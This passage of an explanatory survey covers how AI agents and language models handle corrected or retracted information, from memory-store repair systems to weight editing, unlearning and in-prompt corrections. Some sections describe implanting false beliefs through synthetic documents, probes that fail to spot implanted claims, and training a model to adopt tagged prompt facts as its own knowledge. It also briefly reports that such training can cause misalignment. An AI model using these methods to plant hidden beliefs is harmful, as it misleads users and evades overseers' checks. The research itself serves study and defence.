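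Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 cases, each with six old memories, one new fact and three questions. A system that rewrote its memories in place answered 42% of the questions about the past, while PACMI answered all of them. This is good evidence against overwriting. The clinic also has reason to keep old records because, if a patient becomes ill, somebody will need to know what the agent believed on the day it shipped the kit.

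Their evidence for spreading the change to dependent records is weaker. PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers, and a version without this step made 11 (p = 0.057). If the step made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear in about 6% of such experiments, slightly above the usual 5% threshold. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest the effect was small because the agent saw five records for each question, nearly always including the new fact, so it could usually work out the consequences itself. It might not be able to do so in a store with thousands of records.

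Most of PACMI's advantage came from another component, which looks for outdated premises in a question and corrects them in the instructions to the model. Without this component, the system gave wrong answers to 50 of the 100 questions that had an outdated premise. The researchers supplied all the links between records by hand, so the experiment doesn't show whether PACMI could find them itself.

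Keeping old records is also risky, because marking a record as revoked has no effect unless the software acts on the mark. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems a revoked policy and its replacement. In one case, the old policy allowed a single reviewer to approve a software release and the new one forbade it. They then asked each system an ordinary question and passed the results to an agent.

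Some of the systems never recorded the revocation. Zep recorded it but returned the old policy without its status, so an application could not filter it out. Graphiti returned old policies by default, and Mem0 did so if a developer changed one setting. Both systems ranked the revoked policy above the current one in every scenario, and agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The agents saw the text of both policies but not which one was in force. Shen and colleagues recommend a program that checks every record as the agent reads it and withholds revoked ones.

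An agent can also lose the history it needs to correct itself. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a finding by Kwon that a memory which keeps an outdated conclusion but drops its source is worse than an empty one, because the agent stays confident and has nothing to correct the conclusion with. An agent that summarises its old notes to save space should therefore prioritise keeping sources over conclusions.

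### Withdrawing before rebuilding

Agents store summaries, search results and step-by-step procedures derived from earlier records, and retracting one of those records may leave a summary partly right. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, propose that the system withdraw everything derived from the retracted record before rebuilding what it can. A rebuilt item must pass tests before the agent may use it, and so must any affected items it depends on.

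Withdrawing affected items first prevents the agent from using them during repairs. If the clinic's agent left its old supplier summary in place while writing a new one, it could ship a kit based on the old summary. Without the initial withdrawal, repairs took about half as long, but every affected item stayed available until the repairs were finished.

Rebuilding everything may not be worth the effort. MemoRepair gives each affected item a value w and a repair cost c, and chooses the set of items with the largest total of

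w − λc

where λ sets how much cost matters. It may choose an item only if it also chooses the affected items that this one needs. Suppose λ is 0.3, as in the main experiments. A summary with a value of 2 and a cost of 10 scores 2 − 3 = −1, so it isn't worth rebuilding alone. But if a shipping checklist with a value of 4 and a cost of 5 is built from the summary, the checklist scores 2.5, and rebuilding both gives 1.5. A standard network algorithm finds the best set exactly.

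On two collections of agent histories, MemoRepair recovered 91% to 94% of what a full repair recovered, at 57% to 76% of the cost. But even a full repair recovered less than half of the affected items. After a correction, MemoRepair rebuilt 45% of the items in one collection and 33% in the other. After a deletion, it rebuilt only 22% and 5%, because many items could not be rebuilt without the deleted source. The remaining items stayed withdrawn, so the agent could no longer use them.

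Zhao and colleagues also found that, after a retraction, Mem0 left 75% to 92% of the affected material available, Graphiti 70% to 89% and A-Mem 72% to 91%. MemoRepair left none, but this is true by definition when the record of dependencies is complete. The figures for the other three systems are higher than the rates in FALLOUT partly because they count what is still available in memory, while FALLOUT counts what the agent published after it had a chance to check.

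### Withdrawing too much

A record that depends on a retracted claim may still be correct. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, measured how often this happens. They gave an agent 24 facts about a supply chain, six of them wrong, let it draw conclusions, and later corrected the wrong facts. With a reader model that made no mistakes, only 682 of 2,630 dependent conclusions, about a quarter, needed to change. They object that measures like MemoRepair's count every dependent item left in place as a failure, even if it is still correct.

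They suggest recording only one *certificate* for each belief, meaning a set of supports that guarantees the conclusion whatever happens to the others. Under the agent's rules, either the maker's certificate (C) or the laboratory's pass (T) is enough to support B, the claim that batch 7 is sterile. Suppose the agent records only that B rests on C. If T fails, the agent can leave B alone. If C fails, the agent works B out again from everything it has, finds that T still supports B, and records T as the new support. Doyle's truth maintenance system likewise gives each belief one current support and looks for another when that one fails.

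Chae and colleagues proved that this keeps every conclusion consistent with the corrected facts, provided that the agent reasons correctly, the dependencies don't change, and the agent can look up all of a conclusion's supports when it recalculates it. In their experiments, the agent made fewer than five recalculations per history with certificates, compared with about eleven when it followed every link, and its final answers were almost as accurate. Asking a language model to list the records that mattered worked nearly as well.

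The choice of links matters more than their number. With the same number of links picked at random, the agent found only about two thirds of the wrong conclusions. Another rule, which records a support only if losing it alone would change the conclusion, also missed some. When C and T both support B, losing either one alone would not change B, so the agent would record neither and keep B even after both had failed.

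How much recalculation this avoids depends on how much spare support the conclusions have. On a public benchmark where each answer depended on every step of a chain, 94% to 100% of the dependent conclusions had to change, so little recalculation could be avoided. Using a language model to identify the supports also took far more tokens than it saved on these short tasks, though it might be worthwhile if each recalculation involved a laboratory test.

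Other systems keep a conclusion if it has any independent support left. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such program, which repairs an agent's memory and its latest answer after someone has identified a faulty record. The program keeps a conclusion even if the only good source left supports just part of it. For example, it would keep a travel plan that sets both a destination and a budget if that source mentioned only the destination.

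The table shows what several systems would do in two cases. In the first, B has both C and T behind it and C fails. In the second, a conclusion needs two supports together, and one of them fails:

| System | Either support is enough | Both supports are needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MemTX | Revokes the conclusion | Revokes it |
| MemoRepair | Withdraws it, and may rebuild it from T | Withdraws it |
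| PACMI | Marks it "needs verification" | Marks it "needs verification" |
| Tether | Shows it as unsettled | Shows it as unsettled |
| Rollback repair (Wang, Yu and colleagues) | Keeps it | Wrongly keeps it |
| Certificates | Works it out again and keeps it | Works it out again and drops it |
| Doyle's system | Keeps it | Drops it |

Only the last two handle both cases correctly without another check, and they require information about how the supports combine. A plain list of links, such as Tether's, doesn't record whether a conclusion needs all of its supports or just one. Tether's answer is still acceptable for a surgical kit, because the agent loses only a little time testing the batch again. Rollback repair's mistake could leave a contaminated batch marked as sterile.

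### Actions that cannot be undone

By the time the agent learns that unit 4 was running cold, it may have shipped other kits from batch 7, and no change to its memory will bring them back.

Rollback repair deals with part of this problem. It traces which plans, tool calls and answers relied on the faulty record, discards those with no other support, and repeats only the steps that the latest answer needs. In 150 test cases about shopping, travel and customer service, it produced a correct new answer 85.3% of the time. The best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair, did so 77.3% of the time and made more calls to the model. But repairing only what the latest answer needs can leave faulty material in memory. When the agent used the repaired memory again, the same error came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the alternative.

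The program can repeat a step with outside effects only if the tool can reset or reverse that step. An agent can cancel an order that is still in the warehouse, but it has to ask people to return a kit that has reached a hospital. For this it needs a record of each kit it sent, where the kit went and which claims it relied on when sending it. The agent should write this record when it ships the kit, since a later search would have to start from a message about an incubator.

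## Removing a false belief from a model's weights

Suppose the language model behind the clinic's agent learned in training that Adams heads the national medicines regulator, but Baker has since replaced Adams. If this claim were in the agent's memory, the agent could mark it as superseded and follow its links to anything that depended on it. The model's weights contain no such record or links, and the weights that produce "Adams" also help produce answers about other things.

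Developers can edit the weights that produce the old answer, train the model on documents about Baker, train it to stop answering "Adams", or put a correction in the prompt without changing the weights.

### Which answers should change

A good correction changes some of the model's other answers and leaves the rest alone:

| Question | Old answer | Right answer now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who heads the regulator? | Adams | Baker |
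| Who is married to the head of the regulator? | Lee | Kim |
| Whom did the current head replace? | Diaz | Adams |
| Who heads the agency that licensed our steriliser? | Adams | Baker |
| Where did Adams study? | Leeds | Leeds |

Two benchmarks from 2023 contain questions like these. RippleEdits, by Roi Cohen and colleagues, has six criteria. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains several of them using the musician Prince. If an edit gives Prince a new sibling, the model should also update its answer about the profession of Prince's sibling. It should name the new sibling when a question refers to Prince by his full name or as the founder of Paisley Park Records. Its answer about his mother should stay the same. MQuAKE, by Zexuan Zhong and colleagues, chains two to four facts in each question. On both benchmarks, early editing methods usually changed the edited answer but often failed to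 update the answers that followed from it.

The right answer to the question of whom the current head replaced depends on whether the model's old belief was outdated or had always been false. The answer is "Adams" because Baker took over from Adams, but it would still be "Diaz" if the model had simply been mistaken and Baker had held the post ever since Diaz left. Editing methods usually receive only a subject, a relation and a new answer, here "regulator, head, Baker", which is the same in both cases.

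### Whether a correct edit can be defined

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that this kind of gap is common. In their view, model editing is a form of belief revision, so judging whether an edited model behaves correctly requires an account of how a rational agent would revise its beliefs. They list 12 open problems. For example, if a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, should it conclude that both are American, both Canadian, or something else? Negated claims often leave many possibilities open in the same way. For instance, "Adams no longer heads the regulator" does not settle who does. The AGM postulates leave similar choices open, but they at least assume a set of beliefs that can be written down.

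An edit also comes without a source, so the model has no basis for weighing it against its existing beliefs. Hase and colleagues doubt that models have learned to do such weighing at all. Models learn from fixed text and fixed human ratings, neither of which requires them to update a belief when the world changes. A few more training steps that make "Baker" more likely after "The regulator's head is" may therefore not cause anything like belief revision. It is also unclear how to edit a credence, since an edit may change the probability of a word without changing the model's stated confidence, or the reverse.

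To get a clear standard, they built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answers. They generated text about 100,000 facts from the database Wikidata, with some properties making others more likely. Where someone studied, for example, affected their probable occupation. They trained a small language model on this text and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model finds the probability of an occupation by summing over the places where the person may have studied:

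Pr(occupation) = Σ Pr(occupation | school) × Pr(school)

If an edit raises the probability that a person attended a certain school to 0.95, and 60% of that school's former students are politicians, that school alone contributes 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 to the probability that the person is a politician.

The edited language model always gave the new answer to the edited question. But when the edit should also have changed its answer about a second property, its answer matched the Bayesian model's only 1% of the time. In one case, changing a person's school should have changed their most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model still answered Hollywood producer. Part of the problem may be the model's size, since it had only 83 million parameters and its probabilities for logically related sentences were inconsistent before any edit.

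The argument that editing is ill-defined is strongest for claims with unclear consequences. It doesn't justify a model's wrong answer about the regulator, because anyone who knows that Baker is the head and is married to Kim can work out that the head is married to Kim.

### Editing a stored association

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the standard editing method in two systems, ROME (2022) and MEMIT (2023). *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers for every word.

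1. *Causal tracing* finds the word and layer whose numbers have the most influence on the answer. The word is usually the last one in the subject's name.
2. An optimisation procedure finds a list of numbers, m, that would make the model answer "Baker" if it appeared at that point.
3. The method changes a weight matrix W by an amount Δ, so that the word's existing input k now produces m. It also tries to keep the outputs m_j for a sample of other inputs k_j.

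The change Δ is the one that minimises

‖(W + Δ)k − m‖ + λ Σ ‖(W + Δ)k_j − m_j‖

where λ sets how much weight the other outputs get. ROME makes one edit at a time, while MEMIT can make many at once across several layers.

The method is fast and changes few weights, but it protects other facts only as far as the sample represents them. The first term also ties the subject to the new answer without requiring the model to use the words in between. Liu and colleagues edited models to give the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue as English instead of French. The models then also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". When they edited in the sentence that her mother tongue is not English, the models still answered "English" when asked for her mother tongue. All nine methods they tried failed on negated questions in all four datasets. A developer who used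 such a method to record that Adams does not head the regulator could therefore strengthen the wrong answer.

Even unedited language models can complete negative sentences oddly, so this test may exaggerate the problem. But the methods also did much worse when the edited model had to judge whether the new fact was true or false, which is a fair test.

The usual way of scoring edits concealed failed edits. Testers often feed a model the words of the expected answer and check whether it predicts each next word. *CRANE* (2026) describes a reasoning model that was edited to identify a photograph of the UNAM Central Library as Brasenose College, Oxford. The model scored almost perfectly on the word-by-word test, but when it wrote freely, it identified the library in its reasoning and explicitly rejected the edit. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) applied edits one after another and tested them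 under more realistic conditions. With all but two of the methods, the edits almost never carried over to reworded questions.

Newer results on the two propagation benchmarks are hard to interpret. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied 100 edits from RippleEdits to several recent models. A version of MEMIT often failed to install the edited fact itself when the names were several tokens long. Scores on the other criteria covered only the successful edits, which numbered between 18 and 99 depending on the model and method, so the scores are not comparable with each other.

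*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) edits a fact together with the other facts that should change along the same chain of reasoning. On 200 MQuAKE cases, this method scored 9.4% higher than the best rival method, and 15.8% higher on chains of four facts. But someone first has to list the facts that should change, and the weights don't provide that information. The score counts an edit as successful if the new answer is merely more probable than the old one.

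### Training on corrective documents

Developers can also train the model further on text about the new fact, most simply a set of questions and answers. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on biomedical and academic facts. The models recalled at least 97% of the facts but answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that chained two of them. For example, a model could learn which gene an embryo expresses and which drug targets that gene, yet fail when asked which drug targets the gene the embryo expresses. The clinic's model could fail in the same way when asked to name the regulator's spouse.

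The missing information was often present in the network but in the wrong layer. When Dai and colleagues copied the model's internal representation of the subject into the layer where it helped most, accuracy on chained questions rose to between 18% and 54%. A training method they then developed to move the information this way nearly doubled accuracy on the Qwen model they tested.

More varied text also helps. Slocum and colleagues used synthetic articles, textbook pages and other documents to teach a model that cakes bake at 450°F. They implanted 24 false claims and judged how deeply each was believed by how broadly the model applied it, how well it withstood challenge and how closely it resembled the model's existing beliefs internally. The documents worked far better than AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT, because AlphaEdit often implanted only part of a claim. Models usually came to believe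 a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Greater variety made little difference to their answers to direct questions but a large difference to whether they used the claim elsewhere.

Slocum and colleagues told one reasoning model to think critically for longer, but this barely reduced its belief in the false claims. Once the model had taken a side in its reasoning, it changed sides in at most about 10% of cases.

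The researchers used truth probes to compare the implanted claims with ordinary knowledge. A probe trained on general knowledge mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Claims supplied in a prompt also passed this test, even though the models abandoned them under pressure. Passing it is therefore weak evidence of deep belief. The researchers then trained probes specifically to find implanted falsehoods. These probes caught most of them but missed every claim about events after the model's training data ended and three of five about somewhat earlier events. At least this kind of probe can fail to distinguish a plausible implanted claim from real knowledge.

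The claim that the regulator has a new head is similarly plausible, so documents about Baker would probably work. However, these experiments mostly replaced true beliefs with false ones, and Hase and colleagues cite earlier work in which inserting falsehoods was easier than correcting a model's mistakes.

### What the extra training can damage

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, measured how replacing some facts damages a model's knowledge of others. They built a network of 432,562 facts from Wikipedia, linking facts that share a person, place or thing. They then trained four models on replacements such as "the capital of France is Lyon" and retested them on facts up to five links away that they had previously got right. In about 139,000 comparisons, roughly 36% of those answers became wrong. Similar names explained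 few of the errors.

The damage was worst for facts with well-connected answers, which is surprising because obscure facts are usually harder for models to learn and retain. Training the model to keep its original answers about a small set of well-connected facts reduced the damage. The correction was fairly intensive, using 150 questions and answers about each replacement fact, so a lighter one might do less damage.

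Training on documents can also make a model bring up their subject where it isn't relevant. One of the models that Slocum and colleagues trained on a false history of the drug Relyvrio mentioned it in advice about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced this problem, as did starting each synthetic document with a marker that the model was not trained to predict. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at answering whether things were real or fictional, although their scores on standard ability tests barely changed.

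*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training models against their own beliefs can cause misalignment, meaning behaviour their developers did not intend. A model that still believes Adams is in charge might also become misaligned when trained on documents about Baker. But the experiment trained models on false outcomes, so it's unclear whether training on true corrections carries the same risk.

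Asking the model directly isn't enough to detect such damage or to confirm that a correction has worked. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false claims about capital cities. When asked directly, the models chose the false answer at least 95.8% of the time. In a card game that relied on the same facts, they made choices based on the false answer only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. Their choices also shifted in the wrong direction on some facts that they still stated correctly. The clinic should therefore test a corrected model both on the fact itself and on tasks that use it, such as addressing a letter to the regulator.

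### Documents that label a claim as false

Training a model on documents that repeat a false claim and call it false can reinforce the belief instead of correcting it. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each synthetic document saying that someone had inserted it to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on belief in plausible ones. The models still absorbed the claims in training, although they could easily recognise the documents as false when asked about them.

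Harry Mayne and colleagues named this effect *negation neglect* in 2026. One of the false claims they used was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents containing this claim and others, with strongly worded denials before and after the text. Averaged over four tests, the model treated the content as false in only about 9% of its answers, no better than a model trained on the same documents without the denials.

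Penman proposes changing the training process instead of the text. Each training document produces a *gradient*, which determines how much to adjust each weight and in which direction. Penman's method, Goggles, uses small networks to alter the gradient so that the model learns the content as fiction. The networks learn to do this from a copy of the model instructed to treat the documents as fictional. With Goggles, the model resisted the claims in 76% to 94% of answers, depending on the test, even though the documents no longer contained denials. So far, Goggles has worked on one small model, and preparing the networks took about 190 hours on high-end chips.

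Slocum and colleagues found a simpler way to prevent the false belief. They trained models on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a false account was true. After training, the models did not believe the account when the instruction was absent. But developers can rarely arrange training text this way. To correct a false belief, it seems safer to write documents that describe Baker as the head of the regulator than documents that repeatedly deny that Adams is.

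### Unlearning

*Unlearning* means training a model to stop producing certain information, such as private data. One basic method reverses ordinary training on the unwanted text while continuing it on other text, by minimising

λ × (error on text to keep) − (error on text to forget)

Of the methods that change the weights, this comes closest to retraction, because it is meant to stop the model from answering "Adams" without making it assert anything else. But the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1, so making "Adams" less likely makes other words more likely, even without evidence for them. If the model answers "Diaz" instead, it has replaced one false belief with another. The developer therefore also has to train it to answer "I don't know". The method can also remove the true belief that Adams once held the post, and it may fail to remove other beliefs that the model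 learned from text about Adams as the current head.

Sutradhar and Roger mention that developers could instead replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. That may be acceptable for keeping a weapon recipe secret, but a clinic needs its model to output either a correct answer or "I don't know."

### Supplying the correction at the time of use

The remaining option is to leave "Adams" in the weights and put "Baker now heads the regulator" in the prompt, perhaps from the agent's memory. This damages nothing in the model, and anyone can inspect or withdraw the correction. But the old belief remains, and the model has to use the new one throughout its reasoning. *TRACK*, the benchmark in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026), tests this on problems in which several facts conflict with what a model has learned. Supplying the correct facts often helped little and sometimes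 made the answers worse. Some models failed to take in the facts, and some took them in but reasoned badly from them. The models included GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini, which are well behind current models.

Sutradhar and Roger tried to make facts in the prompt work more like facts learned in training. Their starting model, Qwen3-8B, often acted on a false fact in its prompt but nearly always cited the prompt as the source. They trained it on documents about up to 10,000 different false facts, with each document preceded by a tag containing its fact. Afterwards, the model tended to treat any new fact in the tag as its own knowledge. On simple questions about facts it had not trained on, it acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt 86% of the time, up from 9% before training. When challenged, it gave up these beliefs more readily than beliefs from training on a single fact.

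This would let a developer correct many claims without retraining the model each time. But the original behaviour is probably better for the clinic. If the agent answers "according to the notice in my instructions, Baker is now the head", staff can see where the claim came from and check it. If it presents the claim as its own knowledge, they can't see the source, and anyone who can write in the tag can plant a false belief.

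### Retracted scientific papers

Scientific journals publicly retract papers that prove unreliable. A model may have read such a paper, articles that cite it and news of its retraction, so retracted papers show whether public corrections reach the weights without any special training. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models had no internet access:

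| Model | Retracted papers it identified |
| --- | --- |
| GPT OSS 120B | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 12% |

When the models identified a retraction, the reasons they gave were often wrong. Their identifications were still better than guesses, since all three models identified the same 14 papers, where chance would predict fewer than one. They also wrongly reported a retraction in only 28 of almost 49,000 answers when given the titles and abstracts of papers still in good standing. So the weights do contain some information about retractions, but usually not in a form that a model can connect with the paper.

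The question's wording may have lowered the scores. Thelwall asked the models to answer "from its title and abstract", and many replied that the text contained no sign of a retraction, as if they had only searched the text. When a title began with "RETRACTED:", the models nearly always identified the retraction. The test also doesn't show whether the models still believe the papers' findings, since a model could reject a finding without knowing that the journal had retracted it.

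An agent with internet access can avoid much of this problem by looking up a paper's status before relying on it. But suppose the clinic's model learned from a retracted study that a certain low-temperature cycle sterilises surgical tools. If the model recalls the claim but not the study, it has no paper to look up and would have to search for current evidence about the cycle itself.
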